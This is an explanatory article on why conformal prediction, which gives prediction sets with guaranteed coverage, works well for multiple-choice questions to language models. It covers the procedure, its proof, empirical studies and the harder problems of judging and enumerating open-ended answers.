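# Why conformal prediction is harder for open-ended language model answers than for classification or multiple choice

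## How does conformal prediction work, and why does it suit multiple-choice questions?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's guesses into sets of answers with a known error rate. The user picks the rate in advance, say 10%, and gets a prediction set for each new case. On average, at least 90% of those sets contain the correct answer. The method treats the model as a black box and does not assume that it is accurate or that the data follow any particular distribution. A bad model produces larger sets. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing the method in the late 1990s. The version in common use goes back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). The number of computer science preprints using the term rose from 16 in 2018 to 224 in 2023, according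 to *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024).

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, look like natural candidates for conformal prediction because they produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, and they sometimes state falsehoods with great confidence. The method can be applied to them almost unchanged on multiple-choice exams, but not on open-ended questions, where the model writes an answer in its own words.

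### The procedure

The common version is called split conformal prediction because it holds back some labelled examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a method that starts with a trained model, keeps it fixed, and adds a calibration set and a nonconformity score. The calibration set consists of n prompts with known answers that the model did not see in training. The nonconformity score measures how badly a candidate answer fits the prompt, according to the model. For a classifier, the usual score is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label, so a label with probability 0.9 scores 0.1 and one with probability 0.05 scores 0.95.

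Write α for the target error rate, so that 1 − α is the target coverage. Then:

1. Run the model on every calibration prompt and compute the score of the true label.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
3. For a new prompt, compute the score of every possible label, and return all the labels that score no higher than the threshold.

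Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and α is 0.1. Then (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. Say it is 0.72, which means that on that calibration question the model gave the true option a probability of only 0.28. Now a new question arrives with four options:

| Option | Model's probability | Score | At most 0.72? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
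| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | no |

The prediction set is A and B. If the model had put 0.97 on option A, the set would contain only A. If it had put 0.25 on each option, every score would be 0.75 and the set would be empty, which is an odd result when the model is totally uncertain. One alternative, adaptive prediction sets, scores a label by adding up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to that label, and a small modification rules out empty sets. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but those sets tend to omit the correct answer too often on hard groups of cases and too rarely on easy ones, which the adaptive score is meant to fix.

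### Why the guarantee holds

The proof starts with 20 scores: the 19 calibration scores and the unknown score of the true label on the new question. If the new question is drawn in the same way as the calibration questions, the true label's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. (This ignores ties, which a little random noise can break.) The true label is in the prediction set exactly when its score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it ranks among the lowest 18 of the 20. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

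For general n, the probability is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ divided by n+1. This is at least 1 − α, and the rounding adds at most 1/(n+1). The "+1" counts the new question, which is ranked along with the n calibration questions.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but true labels then get high scores, which raises the threshold and makes the sets larger. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, where the scores are random noise and the prediction set is a random sample of the labels, just large enough to contain the right one as often as the guarantee requires. The usefulness of the sets therefore depends almost entirely on the score.

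The argument does need exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues call a sequence of random variables exchangeable if shuffling it in any way leaves its joint distribution the same. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they are not independent.

In most of the experiments below, researchers shuffle one benchmark and split it into a calibration part and a test part. The shuffle makes the two parts exchangeable whatever the questions are like, so a coverage of 90% is almost guaranteed. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage over many random splits to find bugs in the code. The informative results are the size of the sets and the coverage when calibration and test questions come from different sources.

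The 90% is also an average over prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which nine people out of ten belong to group A and one to group B, with sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B. Coverage is 90%, as promised, and of no use to anyone in group B. (What researchers can promise for particular kinds of prompt is a harder matter.)

The coverage guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. A user who calibrates once and keeps the threshold will have a true coverage somewhat above or below the target, depending on which calibration questions were drawn. This true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.1, it has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, it typically lies between 88%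 and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider a calibration set of that size enough for most purposes.

Eight calibration questions are too few for a 90% coverage target. The threshold should be the score at rank ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The convention in this case is to set the threshold to infinity and return every label. The guarantee still holds because the full set of labels always contains the correct answer.

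### Errors that come in degrees

Coverage measures only whether the set contains the right answer, but some errors are partial. If a photograph shows five kinds of object, a set that names four of them is better than a set that names one. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same argument from exchangeability bounds the average of such a graded error, called a loss. The loss must have a maximum, B, and must never rise as the threshold gets looser. The share of missed objects meets both conditions, since it is at most 1 and loosening the threshold can only add labels to the set.

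For each threshold, the procedure adds up the losses on the n calibration examples, adds B, the largest possible loss, and divides by n+1. Adding B accounts for the new example, whose loss is unknown and could be that large. The procedure then picks the strictest threshold at which the result is at most α. If the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, the average loss on the new example is also at most α.

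Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. In the example with 19 calibration questions, the number of misses plus one, divided by 20, must be at most 0.1. This allows one miss, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score.

In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues marked growths in medical images of the gut, aiming to miss at most 10% of the growths' pixels on average. With 1,000 calibration images, they missed an average of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

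The guarantee requires a monotone loss, meaning one that never rises as the set grows. The share of wrong labels in a set, for example, is not monotone, because adding a label can raise or lower it. The same paper proves that for some non-monotone losses, the procedure's average loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose. Replacing each loss by the highest value it reaches at any looser threshold restores the guarantee, but can make the procedure too conservative unless the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead shows that monotone losses make the algorithm stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one data point hardly changes the outcome, and that stability is enough to control the average loss. Other stable procedures can therefore control the average loss even when the loss is not monotone.

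### Tests on multiple-choice exams

A multiple-choice question is a classification problem with a different set of labels each time. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), Kumar, Lu and colleagues applied conformal prediction to LLaMA-13B, a model with openly available weights. They tested it on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 fields. To their knowledge, they were the first to apply conformal prediction to large language models in classification tasks.

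The researchers ended each prompt just before the letter of the correct option and used the model's raw scores for A, B, C and D as the next token, so the model never had to write out an answer. They rescaled these scores to sum to one. Because a prompt's wording affects the numbers, they averaged them over ten prompts, each starting with a different sample question. They then randomly split each subject's questions in half, calibrated on one half, tested on the other, and repeated this 100 times.

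With a 90% target, average coverage met the target in every subject, as it should. Coverage in management and computer security was 94%, slightly higher than the upper bound would suggest with about fifty calibration questions. The sets were large. They held an average of 2.4 of the four options in marketing, the easiest subject, and 3.7 in formal logic, where they ruled out only about a third of an option per question on average. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the averages to 1.6 and 3.2.

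Set size still reflected difficulty. Sets were larger in subjects where the model was less accurate, and within every subject the model's top choice was right more often when the set was small. When the set had only one option, accuracy came close to the 90% level in most subjects, well above the model's overall accuracy. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest using set size as a filter, for example to send uncertain cases in a disease screening program to a human.

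They also deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. With a threshold calibrated on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics fell from 90% to about 83%. The deviations were smaller between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. Although the drop in coverage could have been larger, it is serious for a method valued for its guarantee, because the error rate rose from 10% to about 17%.

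Coverage can fall much further even when the questions don't change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that operators often change after calibration. These were quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which controls how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on the most probable option. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, keeping the test settings fixed while varying the calibration settings. Average coverage was 0.902 when the two sets of settings matched and 0.639 when they differed, with a worst case of 0.508.

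A threshold calibrated on flat probabilities works poorly on sharper ones, because sharpening raises the score of a correct but low-probability option towards 1, which pushes the option out of the prediction set. The effect was uneven, and in some combinations of model and dataset coverage barely dropped or even rose. The failure is easy to overlook because it does not appear when an experiment uses the same settings for calibration and testing.

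Later results on the size of prediction sets are mixed. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) covers all 14,042 MMLU test questions with 1,000 random splits. Every method compared reached 90% coverage on average. Prediction sets of about two options were enough even for a stricter guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets.

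Conformal prediction worked less well on medical exams in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026), which tested two models of about seven billion parameters. Coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings, but the sets were large. At the 90% level, they held 63% of the options for the better model in English and 89% for the weaker one in Arabic. Sets chosen at random would need to hold 90% of the options to reach the same coverage, so the weaker model's probabilities helped almost not at all. That model answered 31% of the Arabic questions correctly, compared with 24% for guessing, and two thirds of its sets contained every option.

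These models are all small. Prediction sets shrink as accuracy rises, so a model that gets nearly every question right would return mostly single answers, and the sets would add little information beyond the model's top answer.

More recently, Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025) used prediction sets to eliminate answer options in *Prune 'n Predict*. They compute a set with a 95% coverage target, remove the options outside it, and ask the model the shortened question. This removes the right answer in up to 5% of cases, but they hope the model gains more from having fewer distractors than it loses from these errors.

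Whether asking again improves accuracy depends on the number of options. The experiments covered three models and three datasets, with four, ten and fifteen options per question. With four options, accuracy changed by between −1.19 and +0.76 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The largest gain was on ToolAlpaca, where the model must choose the right software tool for a job. With fifteen tools to choose from, Llama-3's sets contained about two on average, and asking again raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 87.9%. Accuracy rose in 19 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and number of options, and nine of those gains were statistically significant.

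Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a small neural network to produce scores that keep the sets small. In one of the best cases, Gemma-2 on ten-option MMLU, the average set shrank from 7.8 options to 6.1, while coverage fell from 95% to 94%. With these scores, accuracy after the second round was higher than the original accuracy in 24 of the 27 combinations.

### What the option list supplies

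It is easy to miss how much of this rests on the list of options.

The list of options comes with one agreed correct label. Vishwakarma and colleagues assume that each question has a single correct answer, which is hardly controversial for an exam. Step 1 of the procedure needs this true label to score. Checking coverage needs it too, and takes no judgment, because if the key is C, the only check is whether C is in the set. With free text, someone or something has to decide whether a given wording counts as correct.

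The list of options is also complete, so step 3, which checks every possible label, takes only four comparisons when there are four options. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that checking every label could be a problem in general. When the answer is a number, there are infinitely many candidates, but the ones that pass the threshold often form an interval whose endpoints can be calculated with a simple formula.

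Every label on the list also has a score. For open models, the probabilities of the option letters can be read directly. *Prune 'n Predict* and the medical test both got theirs from a single run of the model per question. For closed models, there are substitutes. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) takes the scores for OpenAI's GPT models from the probabilities of the top few tokens, which the company's interface provides. Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, asks the model the same question repeatedly and counts how often it picks each option. Counting is crude, but it shows the advantage of having a list. An option that the model never picks has a frequency of zero, and so the worst possible score, but it is still on the list and a loose enough threshold will include it.

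Finally, a fixed list of options means the procedure can always return the full set. However bad the model and however small the calibration set, returning all four options is certain to include the right one. The full set is useless to the person who receives it, but it lets the procedure meet any coverage target, even 99.9%, by returning every option when the scores are poor. The theory of conformal risk control similarly requires that, at the loosest threshold, the loss on every example be no more than α.

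All of this depends more on the examiner than on the model. The examiner includes the right answer among the options, so the correct drug is one of the four candidates even if the model has learned no pharmacology.

A method designed for free text can also fail on multiple-choice questions. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) describes adapting one such method, which samples candidate answers from the model, to the fixed options of MMLU. The adapted method did not produce valid prediction sets. Doula and Mühlhäuser limited their audit to finite lists of labels because this makes scores directly comparable across settings. Open-ended generation would have made those comparisons less clear.

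One common way to handle open-ended answers, described by Campos and colleagues, is to sample several answers from the model and present them as the options of a multiple-choice question. This gives a short list with a score for each entry, so the usual procedure applies. A robot planner, for example, can propose several next actions, compute a prediction set over them, and ask a human for help unless the set contains exactly one action. But because the model writes the options itself, nothing ensures that a right one is among them.

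## What counts as correct when many different texts are right?

A language model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* might answer "Jane Austen", "It was written by Jane Austen" or "Austen, in 1813". A dataset usually stores one of these, or a short list of variants, as the reference answer. Coverage in the multiple-choice sense would require the prediction set to contain the stored string, character for character, but users don't need an exact match.

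*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) pairs every prompt with an admission function A, which returns 1 if a text y is a good enough answer to that prompt and 0 if it isn't. A prediction set counts as correct if it contains at least one y with A(y) = 1. More recent work, such as *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), uses the same definition.

The ranking argument behind conformal prediction survives this change. For each calibration prompt, replace the true label's score with the lowest nonconformity score among the acceptable answers. The set for a new prompt contains an acceptable answer exactly when that prompt's lowest acceptable score is no higher than the threshold, and this score is as likely as before to have any given rank. (How to find the acceptable answers among all possible texts is a separate problem.)

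The proof is valid even if A doesn't measure correctness. If A accepted every text containing the letter "e", the method would produce sets that include such a text in at least 90% of cases. Quach and colleagues explicitly assume that A is a good proxy for quality.

### The rules in use

Quach and colleagues used a different rule for each of their three tasks. For the trivia questions in TriviaQA, they required an exact match with a reference answer after converting text to lowercase and removing articles and punctuation. This rule rejects "It was written by Jane Austen" if the reference is "Jane Austen".

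In one study, a news summary counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a human-written summary was at least 0.35. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. Suppose the human-written summary is "The court rejected the appeal by the company on Friday". A summary that replaces "rejected" with "granted" shares nine of the ten words, so it scores 0.9 and passes, although it reports the opposite outcome. "Judges threw out its challenge" reports the same outcome but scores 0 because it shares no words with the human-written summary.

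Their third task was writing reports on chest X-rays. They used a model called CheXbert to extract 14 labels from each report, and accepted a generated report if all its labels matched those of a radiologist's report. The labels cover findings such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, but not which side of the body they are on, so a report that puts the fluid around the wrong lung can pass.

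Other rules try to compare meanings. Embedding similarity turns the answer and the reference into lists of numbers and accepts the answer if the lists are close. This can recognise a paraphrase with no words in common, but two sentences that differ only in a date also tend to be close. Entailment rules accept an answer if one text follows logically from the other. "The author's first name was Jane" follows from the reference but doesn't answer the question. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, object to entailment and admission criteria because they can accept incomplete or misleading answers.

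Xu and colleagues' own rule has two stages. They first rewrite the answer and the reference as full statements and accept the answer if a model scores the statements' similarity above 0.8. Two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, then review the rejected answers and overturn a rejection if both agree. This second stage recovers correct answers with unusual wording, but it can't remove wrong answers that the similarity model accepted.

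In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) compared many of these rules on the same answers. They took 998 answers that five systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing, had given to short factual questions. Two people labelled 400 of them by looking up the facts, without seeing the references. The table gives each rule's average score on wrong answers and its average shortfall from a full score on correct ones. For a yes-or-no rule, these are the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

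| Rule | Error on wrong answers (too lenient) | Error on correct answers (too strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Reference appears inside the answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| BEM, a trained equivalence model | 39.5% | 15.3% |
| PEDANTS, a trained equivalence model | 31.8% | 16.4% |
| Model judge, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Model judge, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
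| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own grader, marks an answer correct if it matches the reference and otherwise checks it against a note drawn from Wikipedia. It has the lowest average of the two errors, but they do not matter equally for conformal prediction.

### Strict rules are safe and lenient ones are not

Exact match rejects four out of five correct answers in this test, but it barely weakens the guarantee. Quach and colleagues prove that if the rule used in calibration accepts only correct answers, even if it rejects some of them, the guarantee also holds for actual correctness.

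Let A be true correctness and Ā the calibration rule, and suppose that Ā never accepts a text that A would reject. A set with no correct answer then contains no answer that passes Ā, so every true miss is also a judged miss. The true miss rate therefore cannot exceed the judged miss rate, which calibration keeps at or below α. This holds for any model and however much stricter Ā is than A.

A strict rule for correctness makes the prediction sets larger, because the procedure keeps adding answers until one has the approved wording. It also lowers the highest coverage the procedure can reach, so some coverage targets can't be met.

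Strict labels can also lead to poor choices about how to adjust a model's stated confidence. Feng and colleagues used exact match to choose between adjustments, then checked the choices against human labels on 141 answers. With the chosen adjustments, a system that answers only when its confidence is at least 0.8 would accept 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than with the raw confidence, and reject only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the overall disadvantage was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

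A lenient rule for judging correctness offers no protection against wrong answers. If the rule accepts every text, measured coverage is 100% with one answer per set, but true coverage equals the model's accuracy.

For a rule that makes both kinds of error, a simple bound shows how far the truth can be from the report. When a set contains no correct answer, either the judge accepts nothing in it, which is a judged miss, or the judge accepts something wrong. Call the latter case a false hit. Then:

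true miss rate ≤ judged miss rate + false-hit rate

The bound is higher than the true miss rate because some judged misses are sets with a correct answer that the judge rejected. Subtracting the rate of those sets gives the true miss rate exactly. If 10% of sets are judged misses, 5% are false hits, and 3% hold a correct answer that the judge rejected, the true miss rate is 10 + 5 − 3 = 12%.

False hits are more common than a judge's error rate suggests, because one false acceptance anywhere in the set is enough to cause one. Quach and colleagues sampled up to 20 answers per prompt. If all 20 are wrong and the judge accepts each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others, the chance of a false hit is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With the 2.7% rate of the yes-or-no judge in the table, the chance is 42%.

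Wrongly accepting an answer changes the measured miss rate only when the set contains no correct answer. Suppose 15% of prompts produce such sets, each with 20 wrong answers, and the judge has a 33% chance of accepting at least one answer in each set. About 5% of all prompts would then be wrongly counted as hits, and the measured miss rate would be about 10% instead of the true 15%.

The judge's errors on the 20 texts are probably not independent. If the texts all give the same wrong answer in different words, the judge is likely to treat them alike, and the chance of a false hit stays near 2%. In the worst case, where the judge never errs twice on the same prompt, the chance is 40%. Adding judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of model judge make mistakes in the same places, and Feng and colleagues point out that averaging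 cannot remove an error the judges share.

### How often model judges are wrong

Judging errors are rare when the answer is a number. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions, compared GPT-5's verdicts with a program's on 70,431 model runs for which the right answer was an integer. The two disagreed on 0.69% of runs. *KCSAT-ML* reports no systematic tendency in these disagreements, but GPT-5 was too lenient in 351 cases and too strict in 132. The lenient cases are 0.5% of all runs, but they occur only when the answer is wrong, so they are a larger share of the runs with wrong answers. That larger share is the rate that matters for false hits.

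Legal answers in full sentences are harder to grade. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. Their grades matched the automated judge's on 88.3% of the answers. The judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but lacked detail, and a human would have accepted them.

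A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), with 500 pairs of answers, a judge with the reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919, where guessing would give 0.5. With neither the reference nor background knowledge, it reached 0.645. Part of this gap arises because a correct answer in that test repeats the reference. On 310 summaries, a reference tended to make the judge flag correct sentences as errors, though this effect was within the noise under one of two scoring methods. The paper concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many, as is the case in most open-ended tasks.

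Reference answers are often incomplete, even for trivia. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marks as incorrect are in fact correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. During development, they found 26 correct answers that had been marked incorrect. Judges given only the reference answers scored these around 0.3 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

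Judges do not always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and found that judges often stuck with what they had learned in training. With a real reference, this could lead a judge to accept a correct answer that the reference omits. It could also lead the judge to accept a popular misconception, particularly if the judge and the answering model learned it from similar data.

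Except on the exam benchmark, these judges reject correct answers far more often than they accept wrong ones, which is the safer error for the guarantee. But with 20 candidates per prompt, even a 3% false acceptance rate matters.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

A separate literature studies conformal prediction with noisy labels, and its best-known result is reassuring. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. It calibrated on one person's label for each photograph, about 5% of which differed from the majority vote, and tested against the majority vote. Coverage rose from 90% to about 93%. The model usually gives a mistaken label a low probability, so the label has a high nonconformity score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets.

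The result has exceptions. In simulations with ten classes, random label changes raised coverage, while changing the rarest class to the most common one lowered it. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that for any real noise, some score function makes coverage fall. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that noise can raise or lower coverage, depending on how the scores are distributed.

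The reassuring result does not carry over to a lenient judge. With an admission function, the calibration score is the lowest score among the accepted answers. A false acceptance adds a candidate to this group, which can lower the minimum but never raise it. False acceptances can therefore only lower the threshold, which shrinks the sets and pushes towards too little coverage. False rejections can only raise the threshold.

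In classification, researchers can correct for wrong labels if they know how often they occur. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) summarises the method, which starts from a model of the noise. For example, if annotators replace the true label with a random one 10% of the time, the share of noisy labels that pass any threshold is 0.9 times the share of true labels that pass, plus 0.1 times the share of random labels that pass. Researchers can measure the share of noisy labels that pass on the calibration data, and the share of random labels that pass without any annotation. If these are 87% and 30%, the share of true labels that pass is (0.87 − 0.03)/0.9, or about 93%. The user then picks the threshold at which this share reaches the target.

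A free-text version would need a replacement for the random label, since there is no list of labels to draw from. It would also have to meet the assumption in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) that, once the true label is fixed, the error doesn't depend on the input. A judge that fails mainly where the references are incomplete does not meet this assumption.

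Einbinder and colleagues describe a cruder correction that needs only an upper limit ε on the noise, measured as the distance between the clean and noisy distributions. The user calibrates at an error rate of about α − ε, where α is the target, so a 10% target with ε = 5% means calibrating at 5%. (The paper prints a plus sign, but its argument requires a minus.) Einbinder and colleagues doubt this is useful in practice, because the distance is hard to estimate.

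### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small sample of human labels can restore the average guarantee, though it can't show which of the judge's other verdicts are wrong.

The simplest way is to have people grade the calibration answers and use the judge only to rank candidates. This needs no assumptions about the judge, since a bad judge, like a bad model, only makes the sets larger. For each prompt, the graders can read the candidates from the best score down and stop at the first correct one. With 100 prompts and a 90% target, the true coverage of the resulting threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which may be good enough for many uses.

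Another way is to calibrate on a large set labelled by the judge and use people to measure the false-hit rate. After fixing the threshold, the user builds sets for 100 new prompts and asks people whether each set that passed the judge contains a correct answer. If there are no false hits, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound puts the rate below 3% with 95% confidence. Adding a judged miss rate of 7% would bring the total error to about 10%. If there are five false hits, the upper bound alone is about 10%, which uses up the whole error allowance, so checking 100 prompts is enough only when the judge makes very few false hits.

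Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to a judge's verdicts. The judge gives a verdict if its uncertainty is below a threshold. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain it gives no verdict. They choose the two thresholds on labelled examples so that the error rate among the verdicts given stays below α with, say, 95% confidence. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Searching for the best pair weakens the guarantee, so they also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

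The method assumes access to the truth on the calibration examples. In the experiments, Badshah and colleagues get this truth from exact match, a word-overlap score of at least 0.5, or a seven-billion-parameter model that compares the answer with the reference. The results therefore show that the method can keep a judge's disagreement with another imperfect rule below a chosen level, but not how often the judge is wrong by human standards. The bound also applies to single verdicts, so it doesn't directly limit false hits in a set of 20 answers.

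*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses a few labels to turn the votes of several noisy judges into a probability that the answer is correct, then applies ordinary conformal prediction on a separate labelled sample. This is a classification problem again, with only two possible verdicts. When the judges are unsure, the set contains both "correct" and "incorrect", which reflects the uncertainty but leaves the decision to someone else.

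All these corrections assume that the human-labelled sample resembles later use. A new model may make mistakes that the judge is worse at catching, and the false-hit rate would then have to be measured again.

### Questions with several right answers

South Africa has three capitals: Pretoria for the executive, Cape Town for parliament and Bloemfontein for the judiciary. If the dataset stores only "Pretoria", exact match rejects the other two. This error makes the test too strict, so the guarantee still holds. A better admission function would accept all three.

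With that function, a set containing only "Cape Town" counts as correct. That may be enough for a quiz player, but not for someone who wants to know where the president's offices are. Requiring at least one correct answer is a weak standard when many answers are correct, and for a request such as "name a European river" it means almost nothing. Campos and colleagues see an opportunity here, because a set can show several valid answers where a single prediction would show only one. But for that to work, the guarantee should cover more than one valid answer.

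Conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to graded errors, can handle questions with several right answers if someone has listed them. The loss could be the share of right answers missing from the set. If the question asks for South Africa's three capitals, a set with Pretoria and Cape Town but not Bloemfontein has a loss of one third. Adding answers never raises this loss, as the theory requires. Campos and colleagues also describe an application to open-ended questions that controls the best word-overlap score in the set. This gives partial credit for wording and avoids an arbitrary cut-off for correctness, but it keeps the faults of word overlap.

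When experts disagree about which answer is right, a common response is to treat the majority vote as the truth. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) tests this on simulated data with three overlapping classes, where even a perfect observer could not always tell which class an example came from. Sets calibrated on the majority label contained the true label much less often than the target rate, because the vote discards the uncertainty about ambiguous examples and the threshold no longer reflects it.

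The proposed remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, calibrates on several labels per example, which reflect how the experts disagree. Labels for the same example are related, so the calibration data are no longer exchangeable with a single new case. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the method therefore guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, which is 80% when the user asks for 90%.

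### Essays, advice and stories

Some tasks hardly have a correct answer to store. Law exams are a mild case because they come with a reference solution. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law cases, uses language models as judges because adequate essays can differ widely in wording. It takes the median score of three judges from different developers, which limits the effect of one unusually harsh or generous judge. To check the scale, it also has the judges grade the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an essay that merely repeats the facts.

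Human examiners may not agree on such essays either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes one answer from the Thai bar exam that three examiners scored at 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 did so because it omitted the decisive section of the law. Three model judges scored it at 5.5, 5.5 and 6. If the admission function required a score of 5, the answer would be correct according to two of the three examiners and all three models. This is one example, and probably an extreme one, but an admission function would still have to classify the answer as correct or incorrect.

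Disagreement is also common in less specialised work. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked the errors in the same summaries. Scored against one group's marks, the other group's marks had an F1 (where 1 is perfect agreement) of about 0.3 for the location of the errors, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the type of error also had to match. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) put 90% prediction sets around the scores of model judges. The sets held about three possible scores for coherence and relevance, and about five, close to the maximum, for fluency and consistency. Coverage met its target throughout, but the fluency sets were so wide that they gave almost no information about the score.

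Advice and fiction have no model solution. The only available standard is what people prefer, so some researchers calibrate judges against human preferences. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses a chain of judges that compares pairs of responses and skips the uncertain ones. This is meant to guarantee that the chain's choices match human choices at a chosen rate. The best method met that rate in 94.8% of random splits on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, but in only 51.6% on HH-RLHF, which contains human preferences between replies from an AI assistant.

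Quach and colleagues consider real users the most reliable admission function, or else a majority vote of annotators with clear guidelines. They also allow A to be random, so one way to account for taste is to let A be the verdict of a randomly chosen reader. Exchangeability then has to hold for readers as well as prompts, so the people who grade the calibration stories must resemble the people who will read the new ones. A 90% guarantee would mean that nine times out of ten, a random reader with a random prompt finds something acceptable in the set. Readers with unusual tastes could still be disappointed every time. Their disappointment is even harder to see with a majority vote, because a story that 60% of readers accept counts as a full success, though the other 40% may find nothing in the set they want to read.

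## Why can the method not score every possible text and list the good ones?

Even with a rule for recognising correct answers, the method still has to find them. Scoring every option is quick on a multiple-choice exam, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens (50,000²⁰). A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need more than 10⁷⁷ years.

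The prediction set still exists and consists of every text whose score is at or below the threshold. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can check whether a text belongs to the set by running the model on that text once. Calibrating the method and measuring its coverage require only the scores of the reference answers. The 90% guarantee holds for the reference answer, but nobody can give the user the full set.

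A set can be infinite and still useful. If a model predicts a temperature of 21 degrees and the threshold is an error of 3 degrees, the prediction set is every number from 18 to 24, which can be reported by its two endpoints. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) that a practical prediction set must be possible to list or describe compactly, and that sets of texts defined by a threshold are neither. A measure of distance between texts doesn't help, because a set such as "all texts within a distance of 0.3 from 'Canberra'" is well defined but has no endpoints to report.

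Listing the good texts works when the threshold is strict. Suppose the score is one minus the probability of the whole string, and the threshold admits strings with a probability of at least 0.01. The probabilities of all strings sum to at most 1, so no more than 100 strings can qualify. A search can find them easily by dropping any opening whose probability falls below 0.01, because adding tokens never makes a string more probable.

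But correct answers in free text are rarely that probable. If the model gives each token of a 20-token answer a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. A threshold loose enough to include that answer could let in up to about a million strings. For a 60-token answer, the maximum is about 10¹⁸.

### The probability of a string

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, so longer strings tend to have lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. A short wrong answer can therefore outrank a long correct one.

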